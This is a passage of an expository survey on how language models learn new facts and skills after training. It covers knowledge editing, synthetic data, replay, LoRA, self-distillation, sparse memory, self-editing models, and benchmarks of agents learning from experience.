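New facts can also leak into unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 odd texts, one at a time. One of these associated joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it went on to describe polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion. The team measured the leak by comparing a keyword's probability before and after training:

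leakage = average of P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

The average is over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. Leakage was common if the model, before training, gave the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in the training text, and rare above that level. This pattern held for three families of models and fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a few updates that strongly contradict a model's predictions can do a lot of damage. Sun and colleagues reduced the leakage by 50 to 95 percent, either by rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising keyword more gradually or by discarding the largest changes to the weights.

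Knowledge editing is meant to be more precise. Methods such as ROME locate the weights that seem to hold a particular fact and change only those. But a good edit has to change some related facts and leave others alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats these two requirements as one problem. If an edit changes the director of *A Journey Through Time*, the model's answer to "Whose film won in Lisbon?" should change too, but its answer about the film's length should not.

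Models edited to hold a new fact often fail to apply it to related questions. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, found a gap of up to 24 percent between models' performance on edited facts and on facts that followed from them. Editing can also change answers that should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 100 deliberately false facts. It then correctly answered 76 percent of new questions about the consequences of those facts, but only 10 percent of questions that the edits should not have affected. Adding examples of facts that should stay the same to the training data raised accuracy on the unaffected questions to 52 percent, close to the 54 percent of a model without the edits.

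### Why restatements help, and what they cost

Varied wording makes a fact much easier to learn. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrasing raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. Yet in experiments by Berglund and colleagues, training on 30 wordings of each fact did not help models reverse it, as in going from "A is B" to "B is A". Both results make sense if a restatement mainly teaches the relation it expresses. Paraphrases help a model handle new wordings, but it also needs training text that states the reversals and consequences.

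Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. Their program lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then has a language model describe how each pair or group of three is related. If one passage connects Barrington with her film and another connects the film with Lisbon, a new text can connect Barrington with Lisbon. The new texts state relations that the source only implies, without adding information to it.

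Training Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, expanded from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, without access to the originals during the test. Training on the originals alone lowered its accuracy, and training on plain rephrasings helped much less than training on the expanded text.

Yang and colleagues also derived a formula for how accuracy should grow with the number of synthetic texts, t:

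accuracy(t) ≈ p + C (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of relations that the source states outright, and C limits how many more the program can deduce from it. Group k contains a share μ(k) of the relations, and each new text has a chance a_k of supplying any given relation in that group. The program soon finds the relations that many paths connect, but takes much longer to find the rest. Progress therefore slows and stops at p + C, because rewriting the source cannot supply relations that the source does not imply.

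Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, extended this approach with seven fixed instructions, such as asking for a case study or a teacher's explanation. They generated 3,200 rewrites of each of 200 short Wikipedia passages. After training on the rewrites, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 91.3 percent of questions without seeing the passages, nearly the same as the original model scored when given the passages. Training on the same amount of plainly rephrased text gave 86.9 percent. Variety probably mattered less here because the answer to each question is a phrase in the passage.

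That training used 120 million tokens, or about 600,000 for each passage of roughly 150 tokens. Generating the text costs extra, though Tang and colleagues matched the result of Yang and colleagues with a text generator about 50 times cheaper than GPT-4-Turbo. Without this training, the Llama model scored 60.4 percent on Yang and colleagues' questions when it could look up the relevant passages, more than either team achieved through training alone. Combining training with lookup gave 62.6 percent.

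Training may be worth the effort when a model needs to work out the consequences of new facts. Zheng and colleagues trained models on synthetic news articles and examples of good and bad answers. These models got 65 to 79 percent of all questions right, compared with 54 to 63 percent when the facts were in the input, and they improved most on questions about consequences. They were worse at recalling exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed, until the team also put ten relevant facts in the input. The method used 210 articles and about 28,000 pairs of answers for 542 facts, or more than 50 pairs per fact, plus a similar number of general examples to protect old abilities.

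Some methods need less compute. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose its own study strategies. The trained model scored 66 percent on a set of factual questions, about four times the score of plain fine-tuning. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) randomly corrupts the training input, which creates variety with almost no extra compute. But as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, a model cannot train on an unlimited number of synthetic documents.

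### Teaching a new word

All these methods change weights that the model also uses for other things. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes adding a word to the model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding. In the large K2-Horizon model, that would mean training 6,144 numbers and leaving about 375 billion unchanged. If the new word is not in the input, the model's output stays exactly the same, so the training cannot make the model forget anything or leak into ordinary answers.

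*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) applies this method to several concepts. To teach a word for long answers, the researchers start its embedding from that of an unrelated existing word. They then add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary prompts, with the new word in the gap. They pair each prompt with a long answer, labeled as preferred, and the model's usual answer, labeled as rejected. The long answers averaged about 1,510 words and the usual ones about 780. Training adjusts the new word's embedding until the word makes long answers more likely.

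This worked only because the frozen network could already write long answers. Training found an input that brings out this ability, which the word now names. A word learned this way can be useful even when no English word fits, because the model may represent a distinction that people have never named.

Success with an unfamiliar concept would be harder to interpret. An embedding contains thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can hold some new information, perhaps even a fact or two about Daphne Barrington. It could also combine several concepts the network already has. But every later step uses the old weights, so the embedding can't add a kind of computation that the network can't already perform. In a similar experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained only a set of input vectors on their celebrity facts and left the weights of a Llama model fixed. The model still could not reverse the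 facts.

A failure would also be ambiguous, since the network might lack the concept or training might not have found the right embedding. A better test would use a concept that researchers have good reason to think the model lacks, and check whether the model can apply the new word to cases unlike the training examples.

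## Methods that write experience into the weights

To teach a network more than a new embedding can, developers have to change the weights that do its computing. Methods differ in which weights they change, what signal drives the change and how they preserve the network's existing abilities.

### Replay, penalties and adapters

Replay mixes examples of old material into the new training data. The linear unit from earlier shows why this helps. It had to keep outputting 1 for the input (1, 1) while learning to output 0 for (1, 0). At a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the new example followed by a step on the old one moves its weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.375, 0.625). If these two steps are repeated, the weights converge to (0, 1), which gives the correct output for both inputs.

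Replay works only if developers still have the old data, and the amount to rehearse keeps growing. For this reason, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues call replay effective but inefficient in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They add that modern models go through many stages of training, so developers must rehearse the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its knowledge.

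Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs the old examples only once, to work out how much each weight matters. Later training then minimises

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's own outputs on the old task. If a small change in a weight would greatly alter those outputs, the penalty keeps that weight close to its old value. The method stores two extra numbers for every weight.

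In the linear unit, both weights matter equally to the old example, so let F be 1 for each. With λ also at 1, the penalised loss is lowest at weights of (0.25, 0.5). The unit then outputs 0.25 instead of 0 on the new example, and 0.75 instead of 1 on the old one. The perfect solution, (0, 1), lowers one weight and raises the other by the same amount, so the old answer stays the same. But the formula penalises each change separately, even though the two cancel out.

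Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the old weights fixed and add a small trainable correction. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A square matrix as wide as the large K2-Horizon model has 6,144 × 6,144 weights, or 37.7 million. At rank 8, B has 6,144 × 8 weights and A has 8 × 6,144, for a total of 98,304, or 0.26 percent of the original number. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

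The adapter can still damage old abilities while it is in place. Its low rank limits the number of directions in which the weight matrix can change, but old abilities may depend on those directions. According to earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues, a model trained with LoRA usually forgets less than one trained with full fine-tuning, but also learns less.

### Why a model's own outputs cause less forgetting

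The choice of training text can also protect abilities the model already has. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from people or other models, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, an approach called on-policy training.

Suppose a question has two right answers. The model gives the first a probability of 50 percent and the second 10 percent, and the other 40 percent goes to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer would tend towards 83 percent for the first and 17 percent for the second, the same proportions as before without the wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always give the second answer would push it towards 100 percent. Both models would always be right, but the fine-tuned one would have changed much more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much:

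KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all answers y, where π₀ denotes the original model's probabilities and π the new ones. The result is 0.51 for the reinforcement learning and 2.30 for the fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* includes a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the fully correct solution closest to the original model.

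To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small image network to label digits as odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct label for a picture of a 4. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about pictures of clothing. KL(π₀‖π), measured on the digits, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The version above, which compares the models in the opposite direction, accounted for 93 percent. Measures of how far the weights had moved, including one that weighted each change by its importance much as elastic weight consolidation does, accounted for only 34 to 58 percent.

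The team also trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics. Divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

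Reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers and supervised fine-tuning does not, but this difference does not explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. A version trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot as little as one that also penalised its mistakes, while a method that used other models' mistakes forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning can even cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the training answers are close enough to what the model would have produced. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate the closest fully correct set of labels, and training on it caused the least forgetting.

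Each model in these experiments learned a single new task, and nobody has tested the pattern on the largest models. It is also unclear why a large change in a model's answers to new questions would damage unrelated skills, although the collisions Ren and colleagues describe are a plausible cause.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

Reinforcement learning needs something to score the answers, which developers often lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get a similar benefit from demonstrations alone. They run the same model in two roles. The "teacher" receives a question x together with a demonstration c of a good answer, and the "student" receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token the software compares its probabilities with the teacher's. Training then reduces

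KL( π_student(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c) )

The student learns to answer as if it had seen the demonstration. The training stays on-policy because the student generates the answers itself. The team found that the reverse direction of the divergence worked better in practice.

The method depends on a teacher that is accurate and close to the original model. On a tool-use test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42 percent of problems unaided and all of them when given a demonstration. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

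To test the model's learning of new facts, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions were directly about these facts, while others, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year, depended on them indirectly.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
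| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the input, no training | 91% | 100% |

The results on the indirect questions suggest that self-distillation transfers to the weights some of the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its input.

The team also trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in succession. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on another began.

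Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that is good at in-context learning. On the science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-weight models did four and seven points better. Some forgetting remained. The trained models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text, and it was difficult to use the method to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that did not already reason that way.

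*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to feedback. The teacher sees written feedback on the student's attempt, such as a program's error message, and its probabilities indicate which of the student's tokens to change. This method also helped larger models more, and it could do worse than standard reinforcement learning in weaker ones. If the feedback is misleading, the model can end up with nothing useful to learn.

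A teacher model can also make it harder for a model to learn updated facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a variant of self-distillation that used the model from the previous training stage as the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in stages on tool use, finance and biology finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But the distillation methods were poor at replacing facts that had changed on Wikipedia. The earlier model still gives the outdated answers, so this weakness may come from using it as the teacher rather than from the original self-distillation method.

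### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning avoids interference by storing facts in more separate sets of weights. Lin and colleagues use a model with 1.3 billion weights and a million memory slots in one layer. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trained weights. For each token, the layer finds up to 128 slots with the best-matching keys and mixes their values.

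Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

score = (slot's share of memory use in this batch) × log [(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those that used the slot. A slot that accounts for 4 percent of memory use in the new batch and appeared in 10 ordinary batches scores 0.18, while a slot that accounts for 10 percent but appeared in 990 ordinary batches scores 0.001. Training changes the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, about half a million numbers out of a billion in the memory, and leaves everything else fixed.

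In "Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning," a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in several wordings. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions then fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from using plain gradient descent instead of a variant of Adam, but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same algorithm.

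The ranking step needs no information about where one task ends and another begins, which suits a deployed model. But it requires a memory layer, which Lin and colleagues built into their model before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and reports that these models also learn quickly with little forgetting. Both papers mainly test factual questions, though. A new skill may involve computation throughout the network, and it is not obvious that changing a few memory slots could supply that computation.

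### Fast and slow weights

An ordinary transformer has two extremes of memory. The keys and values in attention are new for every input, while the weights never change after release. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network between the two whose weights change as the model reads. For each token, this memory network M tries to predict a value v from a key k. Its error is ℓ = |M(k) − v|², and its weights change as follows:

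S ← bS − c∇ℓ

M ← (1 − a)M + S

A large gradient means the token was surprising, so the memory changes more. S carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, because what follows a surprising event is often worth storing too. The number a controls forgetting, and when a = 1, the old contents are erased. The model sets a, b and c for each token using rules it learned during ordinary training.

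The largest Titans model, with 760 million weights, averaged 52.5 percent on a set of language tests, against 48.6 percent for a transformer of the same size. The advantage was greater in long texts. In one test, models had to find a single piece of information in 16,000 tokens. The best version of Titans succeeded 95 percent of the time, while three earlier designs that also compress their past input into a fixed-size memory always failed.

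The memory's weights change while the model processes an input, but what they hold is lost once the input is gone. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes this updating as in-context learning. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning during use.

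*Nested Learning* tries to make knowledge last by replacing one block of weights with a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000, and each update uses the gradients that have built up since that block's last one. A fast block adapts quickly but also forgets quickly. If it loses something important, a slower block may still hold it, and the fast block can get it back because training links the starting values of the two. Updating takes a moderate amount of computation because only a few blocks are due for an update at any time.

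Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights to their design, called Hope, by training them further on 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort text into a growing list of categories, such as 77 kinds of banking enquiry. Hope was more accurate than both elastic weight consolidation and the same Llama models using in-context learning. The models did learn in sequence, but each step only added another category to the same kind of task.

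### Updates that models design themselves

In all these methods, people decide how the update works. SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), leaves part of that decision to the model, which writes a "self-edit" containing training data and settings for a round of fine-tuning. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that so many options would be hard to search and test.

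SEAL learns to write better self-edits by trial and error. The model proposes several, and the software fine-tunes a separate copy on each and tests the copies. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind that worked. SEAL was tested using a Llama model with a billion weights on ARC, a set of puzzles that require finding a rule from a few coloured grids. After training, 72.5 percent of the model's self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20 percent without that training. The unmodified model solved none of the puzzles.

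The test covered only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5 percent means 29 successes out of 40, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with well-chosen fine-tuning. The search also takes a lot of compute, since one pass over the 11 training puzzles required 165 fine-tuned copies of the model. The result shows that a model can learn to arrange a single useful update, but the researchers applied each self-edit separately in this test, so they did not measure whether one update can build on another.

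In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its own weights without gradients. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. In each session, the model could write and run code to examine its internal representations, change the weights and compare its performance before and after. The software blocked gradients and training algorithms, so every change came from the model's own reasoning.

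The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a particular type, which affects how quickly those layers' running memory fades. As a result, fewer answers ran past the 16,384-token limit. In one case, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without answering. The gain therefore seems to come largely from finishing more answers rather than from greater mathematical knowledge.

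The model in use improved over eight sessions, but the learning was not cumulative, because every session started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the previous one. In five of the eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit, so nothing changed.

The experiments do show that the model can diagnose faults. In another test, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of the model, which reduced its accuracy to zero. Told only that some values were corrupted, the model found the matrix and limited its extreme values, which brought accuracy back to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Accuracy would have reached 55 percent if the model had changed only that matrix, but it also altered 19 undamaged ones. Smaller models did much worse. One with 9 billion weights edited itself, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent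 to zero.

### Many updates in a row

A deployed model might need hundreds of updates, but *RL's Razor*, SEAL's puzzle test and the self-rewriting experiments measure only single improvements. Self-distillation has worked for three skills learned in succession, and sparse memory fine-tuning for 1,000 similar facts. Two studies from late 2026 examine more closely what happens as updates accumulate.

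Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, work with models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, so a range of values ends up at the same level. If neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, anything between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. The method stores new knowledge inside that range:

w = ŵ + M tanh(s · BA)

ŵ is the released weight, M is the distance it can safely move and s is a fixed scale. B and A form a low-rank adapter, from which each weight takes its own entry. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its range, and rounding recovers the released file exactly. The model in use still behaves differently, so tests of the released model do not carry over to it.

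Staying within the range did not prevent forgetting. After five later updates, the model kept only 19.3 percent of what it had learned in the first task. Replaying some of the earlier material raised this to 84.8 percent. After learning 3,000 facts in sequence with replay, the model recalled 31.0 percent of them, about half of the 61.2 percent it recalled after training on all of them together. Without replay, it recalled only about a fifth as many as it did after training on them together.

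The ranges also fill up. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the team estimated that the total stored over all updates would reach only 2.3 to 3.4 times the amount stored for the first task. Rounding the weights again and issuing a new file makes room for more. In two separate runs, the team trained an 8-billion-weight model on six tasks in sequence, using replay and issuing a new file after every second task. At the end, the model kept at least 92.8 percent of its original score on every earlier task. But it lost much of its plasticity, as its score on each new task, measured just after learning it, fell over the sequence from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other.

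*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest sequences. It follows small Qwen models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, over 127 simulated working lives of up to a year. Each day a model attempted 30 shopping or customer-service tasks for simulated users. Each night it trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, along with a replay of recent lessons. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then declined, and changing the adapter's design did not prevent the decline.

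The alternative was a separate model that judged each attempt from the user's reaction. One version counted polite thanks as success, and three of five models collapsed after training on failed attempts on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five models close to what they would have achieved with perfect knowledge of the outcomes, but only for about two weeks. By day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own attempts, even though their lessons were still accurate. Kongsilp attributes this to the stricter judge accepting too few lessons.

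Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end up with worse results (rank correlation −0.81). Replay and adapters cannot correct false lessons. Users cannot always provide accurate lessons either, because in the customer-service tasks they could not see whether the model had carried out their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the lessons it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

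## Learning without changing the weights

Developers can avoid the damage that repeated updates do to a network by leaving its weights unchanged and storing experience as text. False lessons in the text can still do harm, but people can read and delete them, and deleting all the text restores the original system exactly. It is less clear how much a frozen model can improve this way.

### Where experience goes and where it gets lost

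*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks such as exploring an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. An agent, meaning a model that works in steps through a harness, answers 40 questions by querying the database. The database stores electronics prices in whole cents and other prices in dollars, but nobody tells the agent this. Suppose it finds out on the third question.

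The simplest way to keep this discovery is to leave every query and result in the model's input, so that attention can use them later. Nothing is lost until the input reaches its maximum length, roughly a million tokens in many models of 2026. But Asawa and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on recent questions and often held on to early mistakes, even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Stored facts can also go out of date. Halfway through the task, a second column appears with updated electronics prices while the old one stays in place, so a model that reuses its earlier queries will read the wrong column.

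Once the input gets too long, the harness can replace the older part with a summary, which is known as context compaction. If the summary records only that the agent "checked the price columns", the detail about cents is gone. Yet compacting early sometimes helps, because it shortens an input that the model may handle badly. In a board-game test described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the model's limit. With the same change, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

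Retrieval systems keep records outside the input and search them when needed. Mem0, one such system, extracts facts at every step and supplies the ten that best match the next step. It might fail to extract the fact about cents, or might not retrieve it for a question about the average cost of headphones.

Finally, the agent can write its own notes. It then has to guess what will matter later, and whatever it leaves out is lost at the next compaction. *CLIN* (2023) already described an agent that kept a written memory while it repeated simulated science experiments, such as growing a plant. It scored 23 points higher than an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes, and its memory raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

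### Measuring gain

A strong model may do well on the fortieth question simply because it is good with databases. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every question. For question t, the gain is the difference between the two rewards:

g_t = r_t(with experience) − r_t(without)

In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose the question is how many verified purchases the electronics section contains. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. If the same agent starts fresh and needs three queries, it scores 0.80, so the gain from remembering is 0.13.

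To compare different tasks, the team divides the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

R is the average reward and R_max is the highest possible reward. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, averaged 0.551 on the database task with experience and 0.205 without it. Since R_max is 1, its normalised gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6 percent.

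No learner could score 100 percent on this benchmark without cheating, because it would have to answer even the first question correctly before making any queries. The benchmark's developers have not yet published human scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap to 100 percent a good human learner would close.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains:

- fixing 19 bugs in two software projects;
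- working out which radio channels are in use from 90 scans;
- estimating patients' survival from 20 sets of data on a fictional disease;
- answering the 40 database questions;
- playing 120 poker hands against opponents with fixed habits;
- forecasting furniture sales in 12 successive years.

In each domain, the problems share hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them. In the radio task, for example, transmitters go silent for long periods. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.22 when it had only the current scan and 0.51 when it also had earlier scans, which showed transmitters that had since gone silent.

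The table gives the overall results for two models in several systems. "Plain context" keeps the whole history in the input, and "notepad" has the model rewrite its own notes at every step. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Codex is OpenAI's programming harness. Reward is relative to GPT-5.4 without experience, while gain is relative to the same system without experience.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
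|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

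Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is true of reward but less clear for gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context had nearly the same gain, with wide margins of error. By late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page showed Mem0 ahead on gain, at 22.4 percent against 18.9 percent for plain context. The length of the tasks also favours plain context, because a sequence of at most 120 problems creates much less need to discard information than months of work would. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the team did not test any method that changes weights.

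Memory sometimes made results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over the 120 poker hands when it started each hand fresh, but only 115 with its notepad. On the disease data, the same system had a positive gain because its estimates improved with experience, but they were still worse than using the study's overall average for every group of patients. Gain and reward therefore have to be read together.

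In some failures, the system didn't use information it had. In one run, an agent had seen family history and test results for the fictional disease in earlier studies, and its notepad held relevant material. When the fifteenth data set lacked those variables, the agent decided that the groups they defined "don't apply here" and gave all 28 groups the same estimate. In the sales task, an agent overreacted to its latest score. It decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales for five years. A year later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16 percent a year for the same product.

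### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose a task that takes people many hours to learn for its benchmark, EBR-bench. The task is to play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days, which include 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours.

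A standard run has ten playthroughs. The agent gets the rulebook, a map and a card database, but has to discover the objectives. It is told that only the last two playthroughs count and that it can use the first eight to explore. The model's context fills up several times in each playthrough, so only its notes and the compaction summaries carry specific lessons forward. A run's score is the better of its last two playthrough scores, and Epoch AI averages this over five runs, or ten for some older models.

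When the benchmark launched, the agents hardly learned. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on July 1, reports flat scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even over 30 playthroughs. Newer models outscored those of a year earlier only because they started higher.

The agents' play suggests why. Each day ends when the player's deck runs out, and damage, which the game calls fatigue, removes cards from the deck. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 per round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so their days lasted fewer than eight rounds, and neither got better at avoiding fatigue. They also experimented little with their choice of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

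Poor notes were only part of the problem, because how much a frozen model benefits from its notes also depends on how well it can act on them. When Epoch gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so these models were better at following explicit steps than at applying general advice.

Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game to compare with the agents. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. Thirteen stayed in the study. They played a text version that gave them almost the same information as the agents had. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

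To measure learning, Epoch compares the standard run with a shorter one:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a ten-playthrough run − best of two in a two-playthrough run

In the run with two playthroughs, the agent has no time to practise and knows that both count. At the end of July, these learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

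According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let players avoid much of the fatigue and slow travel that make the game difficult. The best human player had also used it, and earlier models had played it without realising its potential. Epoch banned the card on September 22 because it wanted to measure how well players learn the whole game, not whether they discover one trick. Astra's perfect scores alone do not show how much it learned from practice, because that also depends on what it would have scored in a short run.

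Later results are stronger. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, written for Epoch, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou evidently does not count the October gains as substantial, perhaps because the largest appeared in only one setting.

Epoch measures human learning differently, by comparing a person's final two playthroughs with their first two. People knew that their first attempts would not count, so they might have tried less hard at first and seemed to improve more than they did. Epoch saw no sign of this in the game records. If it did happen, the newest models are even closer to human learners than the comparison suggests.

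Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark in July, praised the design of the game tasks but concluded that the test "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that its set-up may hide some of what the models can learn. The auditors found contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in the agents' notes, so they suggested making the agents reorganise the notes regularly. They also wanted Epoch to warn agents before each compaction, time compactions to match natural breaks in the game, and use the same compaction method for every model. Epoch declined all of these suggestions, replying that keeping notes in order and coping with compaction are part of the ability it wants to measure, and that people will normally use models with the developers' own compaction tools.

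Epoch did respond to two other suggestions. The auditors had asked for runs without notes or compaction. Epoch considered these impractical in such long games and pointed to the two-playthrough runs as an approximation. It also tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but dropped them because the extra practice cost a lot and had little effect.

The auditors' criticisms cast more doubt on the flat July results than on the later gains. A flat score could mean that a model cannot learn, or that compaction kept interrupting it at bad moments. A model that improves has learned despite such interruptions. The timing of the change is less certain, because Epoch also revised the scoring, the instructions to agents and the compaction settings between July and October.

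### What useful notes contain

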